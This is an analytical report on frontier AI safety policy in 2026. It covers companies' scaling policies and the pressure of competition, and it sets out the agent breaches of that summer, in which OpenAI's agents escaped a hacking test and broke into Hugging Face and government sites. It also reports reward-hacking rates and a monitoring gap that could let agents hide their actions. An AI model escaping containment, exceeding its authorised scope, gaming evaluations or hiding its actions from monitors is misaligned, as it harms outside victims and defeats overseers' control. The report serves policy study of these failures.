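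The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations for Deep Think. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When asked again, Google said it had carried out additional safety evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

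A score that more than doubles looks like a material increase in performance. But being better at puzzles doesn't necessarily make a model more useful to someone building a weapon, so Google could reasonably have expected the earlier results to hold. If it did run more tests, the dispute is mainly about whether it should have published the results. Gallagher's account also comes from one side of the dispute, and the timing of the two releases is only circumstantial evidence that they shared a model.

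Anyone could compare the puzzle scores, but only Google knew which safety tests it had run and on which model. OpenAI had a similar dispute with critics that month over GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher's account gives no evidence that Google was hurrying to keep up with its rivals, though it may have been.

### Competition, bad thresholds or learning

Anthropic's own staff give the best evidence that competition changed its policy. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher is far more critical of version 3.0 but largely agrees about the cause. She thinks the old policy's requirements were sound and that it failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Two outside researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became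 inconvenient, because investors would not keep funding a developer whose safety promises reduced its profits.

Still, a company that drops a promise has a reason to blame its rivals, since it may otherwise have to admit that it could not meet its own standard. Anthropic was having trouble with that standard. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, it said its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

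In version 3.0 Anthropic redefined the threshold as fitting two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company explained that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a further update to the threshold by August. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November. In one, the company said its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the other, an amended prospectus for investors, it said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

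Vague thresholds can't be the whole explanation, because a developer that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous can wait until it does. Waiting puts it at a disadvantage mainly when rivals are close behind, so competition affects how a company resolves its doubts. Karnofsky, quoted by Gallagher, says the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the opposite finding could have forced a slowdown. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

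If he is right about the pressure, a company should find it easier to admit that it has reached a threshold when the admission has milder consequences. Anthropic's record fits this. While its pledge was in force, it found that it had not reached the old threshold, and nine months after dropping the pledge, it found that it had reached the new one. But the pattern may have nothing to do with the pledge, because the definition had changed, the technology had advanced, and a company that plans to sell shares has to be careful about what it tells investors.

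A clear threshold doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it either. In its framework of August 2025, xAI ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later xAI released a model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. A later model scored 49%. Outsiders could at least tell that xAI had exceeded its limit, because the limit was measurable.

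Some changes look more like ordinary learning. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its main rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced staff to rush. It also admitted to finishing one round three days late. Outsiders, though, can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it was useless or because it was inconvenient. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision. The change may have reflected a realistic view of what any company can defend against, or it may have been a way to make the standard easier to meet.

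The promises a company weakens can help show whether it is responding to competition or learning from experience. A company under competitive pressure should drop the promises that slow it down and keep those that mostly require paperwork, while a company that is learning should sometimes take on expensive new duties as well. Anthropic's rewrite fits competition fairly well, because it removed the pledge to pause and added reports. OpenAI's changes in August 2026 fit learning better, since they were expensive and slowed its research, though it also had a reputation to repair after a public breach. Competition is probably the main reason Anthropic dropped its pledge, and unclear thresholds made the pledge harder to keep. The case that competition drove the other changes is much weaker.

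GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But a race to the top could also reverse, because companies that copied Anthropic's policy in 2023 may copy its exceptions too. OpenAI, however, had adopted its own exception for when rivals are careless ten months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

### Promises that depend on rivals

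Both companies now practise a form of conditional cooperation, taking care as long as others do. This can work well in a stag hunt, where two companies that make such a promise and believe each other will both keep it. It also gives a careless rival less to gain, as in the repeated game. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, too, became more likely to play Unsafe after their rival had.

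OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks have opposite defaults when rivals' safeguards are hidden. OpenAI keeps its requirements unless it confirms that a rival has been careless, so on paper its safeguards stay in place when it lacks information. Unless Anthropic is well ahead, it has to delay only if it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful, so without that evidence it has no duty to delay. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

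Anthropic's condition also gets harder to meet as the number of competitors grows, because the evidence has to cover all of them. If three careful competitors each have an independent 80% chance of being able to prove they are careful, the chance that all three can is about 51%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 12.5%. If Anthropic and these three competitors had all made the same promise, they could all go ahead with weak safeguards even though each would have preferred that they all wait. The company that benefits from going ahead also decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

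Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead has a similar problem. In version 3.0, the promise covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop", which may describe its position since November. But Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. With rivals that close, Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that none of them will soon have such a model.

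Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to judge every developer's safety case, and that countries should harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. For now, the companies rely on evaluators they invite in. METR, one of OpenAI's assessors, also examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

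An evaluator trusted by both companies could tell each of them whether the other's safeguards were real without revealing any secrets. But METR's report on Anthropic was about speed, and Anthropic removed a lot from the public version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster.

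## The AI agent breaches of 2026 and the pauses that followed

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at several companies attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on a computer over many steps. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their training for days or weeks, and OpenAI held back a model it had planned to release. No government had ordered them to, and their rivals kept releasing models. These decisions suggest that competition does not always push developers to cut safety.

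### Who found the breaches, and when outsiders heard

The best-documented breach hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July while trying to solve the test.

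Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by autonomous AI agents. The company had told the police but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI didn't know either. It asked Hugging Face that day whether the attack had affected OpenAI, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details its agents had found, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

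OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent reaching the internet when it wasn't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software, so they took the software offline and tightened some controls. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

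A company might well let a test continue after a warning because it is racing its rivals, or because staff misread the warning. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand at the time how the agents were communicating. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

OpenAI asked the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reports that they found about 700 agents had taken part, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the investigation to the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the alert of 27 June and the decision to carry on.

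Other breaches took longer to come out.

| Breach | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI's agents)** | June | September (the Australian government) | About three months |
| **Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents)** | 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | 3 days; 8 days until OpenAI named itself |
| **Three organisations (Anthropic's models)** | From April | 30 July, from Anthropic | Three months or more for the earliest |
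| **US government websites (OpenAI's agents)** | Summer | 25 September, from OpenAI | Weeks or months |

The dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes the incidents on government websites, where agents sent to gather information went beyond their instructions. The agencies said they had found no harm and no leak of private data. Transluce, later one of OpenAI's four assessors, separately said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

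Google and Meta had also disclosed incidents by the end of September, according to Common Dreams (2026), which cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were investigating tens of thousands more. Many of these must have been minor, but by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

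The shortest delay in the table is for Hugging Face, the victim that was best at noticing intrusions. It runs AI systems that watch for them, and it had its own users to warn. If the victim notices nothing, the public has to wait for the developer to search its records and decide to disclose the breach. The table also makes the industry look slightly better than it is, because it can't include breaches that nobody has found or disclosed.

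### What stopped and what rivals released

OpenAI first halted some development after the Hugging Face attack became public. On 18 August it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

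On 20 September an OpenAI research model got limited access to the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused training and internal use of its most capable models. A few days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model.

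| Period | What stopped | What rivals released or announced |
|---|---|---|
| **August** | OpenAI's training for new releases, and its largest planned run | Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6, a test version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash |
| **20 September to 1 October** | Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon |
| **October** | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The first of Google's Gemini 4 models to reach general use |
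| **November to January** | The start of training for Anthropic's next model | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Neon |

Hindustan Times, 9to5Mac and Bloomberg reported the August releases, and Reuters and 9to5Google reported the September releases. The source for Google's later models is Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, whose *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates OpenAI's release to 17 November.

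Rivals kept releasing models during every pause, but this is weaker evidence of racing than it looks, because models take months to build and most of these would have been nearly ready anyway. The companies that paused also released models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it described its August pause, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* adds that OpenAI upgraded its cheaper model, Sol, to version 6.1 a few weeks later, so it held back only the stronger model of that generation.

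There is no sign that OpenAI lost customers because of a pause. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, while reports in mid-August had put it above $40 billion. These numbers are uncertain, and they measure sales of models that already existed. Any loss from a training pause would show up months later, in a model that arrived late or was worse than a rival's.

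Pausing probably shortens a company's lead. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half the lead, and OpenAI's 11-day pause in September is about an eighth. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI by less than seven weeks, since GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November.

The new model did well in one outside test of the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack. The test, run by the start-up Gray Swan, measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, relaying a TechCrunch report, gives reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that paused, took the first seven places,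 but the results don't show whether the pauses helped or whether both companies were already working harder on the problem. On a different test, of whether attackers can hijack a model with hidden instructions, two of Google's newer Gemini 4 models did best.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October. It had set teams of agents to break out of its research environment, and they found several ways out, which it says it fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's view that agents could not easily have reached the internet while hiding this from its monitors. But on 22 October METR and Redwood reported weaknesses found during an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but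 the two groups had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, so for 22 days a rival that relied on public statements would have thought that OpenAI's training was still on hold. This is the hidden lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. None of its rivals had paused to wait for it, but if one had, it would have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

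### Why the companies held back

The companies themselves say they paused because they feared something worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) admits that the Hugging Face attack did little economic damage, but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

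A selfish company could share this fear. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own research network before they attacked anyone else's, and a developer that can't control its agents can't safely use them for its own work. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm slows down whatever its rival does if the hazard to its own business is high enough. The July attack may have raised the companies' estimate of that hazard. If so, self-interest is enough to explain the pauses, and they tell us little about whether companies would pause over dangers that fall only on other people.

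But fear alone can't explain OpenAI's behaviour, because it had a warning on 27 June and kept its test running. It changed course after a breach that the victim had made public and reported to the police. By September it was reacting to much less. It stopped training over an incident that it said it had contained, and announced this within hours of telling the public about its agents' activity on government websites. Perhaps OpenAI had learned to take such warnings seriously, or perhaps it had learned how the next breach would look in the newspapers, and either would have led to the same pause.

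Share offerings explain the pauses less well. Investors dislike scandals and lawsuits but pay for fast growth, so a planned offering could encourage a company either to pause or to keep going. By mid-September, OpenAI had said that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). It therefore had no imminent offering to protect when it paused on 20 September. Anthropic did go public, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's fear is genuine but infers from the offering that it was not strong enough to make him delay the sale.

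The prospect of liability seems to have mattered more than actual legal costs. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. According to Nautilus, a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the attack, but only on 29 September, after both of OpenAI's pauses had begun. OpenAI could easily pay for the damage so far, but it might not be able to do so as easily after a repeat with a stronger model.

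The threat of federal regulation was weak. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Officials had opened investigations and members of Congress were demanding rules, so the companies had some reason to look responsible. But in Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies facing such a weak threat would do only a little, and halting the training of their best models goes further than that. The explanation that best fits the dates is that the companies feared a worse accident, and the embarrassment of the first sharpened that fear. The pauses lasted between 11 days and a couple of months.

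### Calls to slow everyone down

By then people in the industry were asking for more than pauses by individual companies. An open letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, named the idea, and Amodei took it up in his essay on 12 September. He wants outsiders to confirm that companies have taken enough time over safety, but he does not want them to stop training.

When an earlier open letter asked for a slowdown in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those dangers. He compares studying them in those models to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He argues that current models show how things go wrong, and that an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He was also alarmed that AI had begun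 to speed up the building of its successors.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help because some of these agreements might otherwise be illegal. Last, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because companies can't rely on a speed limit they can't check.

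Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised OpenAI would do the same. He added that the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed that a common slowdown was needed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta, which had held back a model without any agreement. He could be right if the danger to each company is large enough. But in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, one company's delay does not stop its rivals from racing.

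Some politicians think pacing is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes congressman Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a full stop is infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first.

Anthropic has done more on its own than it promised in September. In his November essay, Amodei said that the training delay, from November to January, would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. The company has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. A newly trained model that advances the frontier may not work on its successors for 14 days, except on safety. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el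 ritmo* reports that the company moved more than 100 people from its main capability teams to alignment and security, though outsiders so far have only Anthropic's own statement as evidence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the practical case for evaluators who work inside a company. Outside testers used to get a model shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack came from tests much earlier in development, and the model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check just before release could not have caught it. Apollo sells this kind of work, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

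By December both companies had given independent evaluators access, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a team from METR began receiving employee-like access in October and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's four assessors signed narrower agreements in mid-November.

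OpenAI also fired three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Boise State Public Radio, he said Altman's September promise had been an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. The terms of the agreements support his account, though as a fired employee he may have a grudge. Apollo itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators without enough access, staff or influence on decisions "may not amount to much".

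The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI also published how the perplexity of its models had changed over time and suggested that this could help with pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. If every company published it promptly for unreleased models, rivals could see much sooner whether one of them had sped up, but not how much safety work that company was doing.

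### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants to slow its competitors. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom. But he argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in September and already did the testing it wanted the government to require of everyone. Freedom Bunker quotes a related complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up. He says that rules made for companies that can afford armies of lawyers let those companies write the rules and "close the club" behind them.

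A legal speed limit can benefit the company in the lead. If one company is three months ahead and a law delays every company's next model by two months, it is still three months ahead and has spent less on the race. A company that delays alone loses that time from its lead, as Anthropic did when it waited six weeks while Google and OpenAI released new models. Self-interest is therefore a good explanation for Anthropic's wish to bind other companies, but not for its own delay, unless it delayed in order to be believed.

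A rule can also benefit its author and still be a good rule. Some carmakers found California's exhaust limits easier to meet than their rivals did, but that didn't make the limits any worse for the air. Rules that let a company choose friendly evaluators would be more damaging. Hot Air, an opinion site hostile to Amodei, claims the groups likely to do the evaluating have ties to Anthropic through money, friendship and marriage. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, which would address only some of these alleged ties.

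Karpf worries that pay will compromise evaluators' independence. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He predicts that an evaluator who works beside its staff, doing similar work for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for a job there. But an evaluator whom Anthropic's backers pay just as well is hardly independent. OpenAI's assessors have already faced a similar temptation. Thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying one of them, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

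Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and Karpf cites another critic's observation that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given.

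## The first binding laws on frontier AI and whether companies fear them

By the end of 2026, four laws gave governments some authority over AI developers that did not depend on the developers' consent. California, New York and Illinois each passed one, and the fourth is the European Union's AI Act, which has rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Only the EU law lets officials examine a model themselves, and only its fines are large compared with what the developers earn.

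### What the four laws require

California's law, SB 53, makes the safety framework compulsory. It applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These companies must publish and follow a framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their framework. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) borrow most of these duties.

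| | Main duty | Who can inspect | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | Nobody | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 1 January 2027 |
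| **Illinois SB 315** | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | An auditor whom the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| **EU AI Act, general-purpose models** | Document models; for the riskiest, also reduce risks and report serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

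Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the start date of California's law. The Illinois penalties come from a version of the bill that lawmakers could still amend. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the act the governor signed in July requires a yearly audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the dates.

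None of the three states sets a minimum level of safety. Each developer chooses which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do about them. It can also change these choices, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule, and explain the change three weeks later.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. In California, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or gets hurt. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face seems to meet neither test. OpenAI might still have had to report it under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but only if the deception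 materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The public would not have seen the report, because California keeps these reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymous, aggregated information.

SB 53 gives the state some information about unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law also bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report dangers or violations to the Attorney General. That might reveal problems even without inspectors. But the engineers who exposed the problems at Peach Bottom worked for a contractor, so a similar law might not have protected them.

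New York has a filing requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer may not operate a frontier model there without filing a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement mostly identifies the company's owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down a reactor.

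The European Commission's AI Office has more power. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. The European Commission's *Article 92* of the AI Act also gives evaluators access to source code. Its *Article 101*, in the version of 27 July 2026, applies the 3% maximum fine to companies that refuse documents or access as well, so they can't escape a large fine by keeping evaluators out. Christoph gives a lower maximum for these refusals, 1% of turnover.

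Christoph doubts that the office has enough people to use these powers. The unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and few independent experts can evaluate such models. He cites a report that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

### What regulators have done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, some of the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

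The summer's breaches then became a priority. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said in September it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely on what companies told it. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps not until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

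The Commission may not have the authority to punish the companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach, and some think it covers only models that are already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Commission will not apply the rules while a company is testing a model, but will if the model gets out and affects the EU market. The official says this happened with Hugging Face.

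If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has no authority over tests of unreleased models like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The official's view would let the office punish a company for a test that goes wrong, but not make it run the test more safely beforehand. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around this by treating the breaches as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

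In the United States, the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect by the end of 2026. California sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attack on another company. If the suit rested only on SB 53, the state could win at most $1 million per violation.

### Comparing the fines with a week's head start

As in the earlier payoff example, the fine times the chance of paying it has to exceed the gain from breaking the rule. Take a developer with $70 billion in yearly revenue, roughly what Axios reported for OpenAI in September. Assume that a new model raises revenue by 5%, and that half of the extra revenue goes on computing and other costs. If the developer skips a week of tests and releases the model a week early, it gains:

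$70 billion ÷ 52 × 5% × 50% ≈ $34 million

| Fine | Amount | Time the developer takes to earn it | Chance of paying that would deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, one violation** | $1 million | 8 minutes | Not even 100% |
| **New York or Illinois, repeat violation** | $3 million | 23 minutes | Not even 100% |
| **EU, a tenth of the maximum** | $210 million | 26 hours | 16% |
| **EU, maximum** | $2.1 billion | 11 days | 1.6% |

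California's fine would deter this developer only if the new model raised its revenue by less than 0.15%. A prosecutor might count one rushed release as several violations, but would need 34 violations to cancel the gain. Gallagher also thinks a $1 million fine does little to deter companies of this size.

The EU's maximum fine is large, but the Commission may not impose it. In July it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion, about ten times as much. The AI Act also bases the maximum on the previous year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If the developer in the example made only $20 billion that year, its maximum fine would be $600 million. If the actual fine were a tenth of that, the chance of paying it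 would have to be 56%.

Fines can also take a long time. Christoph notes that the Commission's first cases against online platforms under the Digital Services Act produced no fines within a year. He thinks the platforms still took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions.

The power to take a model off the market may worry companies more. Assuming also that a fifth of the developer's revenue comes from the EU, a month without EU sales would cost it about $1.2 billion. Philadelphia Electric likewise lost far more from the closure of Peach Bottom than from its fine. State lawsuits can also hurt a company more than the fine itself, because they bring bad publicity and can expose internal documents.

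### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model with that rating. OpenAI said in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

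OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods, an ability it calls long-range autonomy. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, examined the wording and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's reading of its framework, the safeguards therefore depend on an ability that no one can reliably show a model to have. Such a condition would suit a company that wanted to avoid a duty very well, though OpenAI may simply have drafted the framework badly.

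California could bring a case under SB 53 in two ways. The law prohibits a company from making materially misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI honestly misread its framework, that exception might cover what it wrote in the introduction. But the law also penalises a company for failing to follow its framework, and that provision has no exception for good faith, though a judge would still have to decide what the framework required.

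Only the Attorney General can bring such a case. Gallagher, writing a month or more after the release, mentions no action by California and says of the companies' rules that "no one is making them" comply. The Attorney General may have investigated privately. The November suit concerned the attack by OpenAI's agents, not this release.

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but before the law took effect, it published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher says this document defines levels of risk without attaching any binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where the state could not enforce them. This suggests that Anthropic feared the law a little and responded by limiting what the state could sue it over. The Federal Trade Commission's power to punish deception gives companies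 a similar reason to promise less.

Illinois's auditors could run into the same problem in 2028. To protect their independence, the bill bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and much of the audit checks whether the developer followed a framework that it wrote itself. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to follow.

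Gallagher also reports that Dean Ball thinks SB 53 may be better for not prescribing methods, since AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but says the companies shouldn't either. She points to American accounting, where an independent expert board sets the rules under a federal regulator's supervision, so an auditor can fail a company for breaking a rule the company didn't write.

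### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A weak law can also do more harm than no law. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen when one company, the developer, builds a general-purpose AI model and another, the specialist, adapts it for users such as hospitals or law firms. The regulator first announces minimum levels of safety. The developer then decides how much to invest in its model's performance and safety. The specialist sees the result and can add more of either before the product goes on sale. The two companies share the revenue, and if either pulls out, both get nothing.

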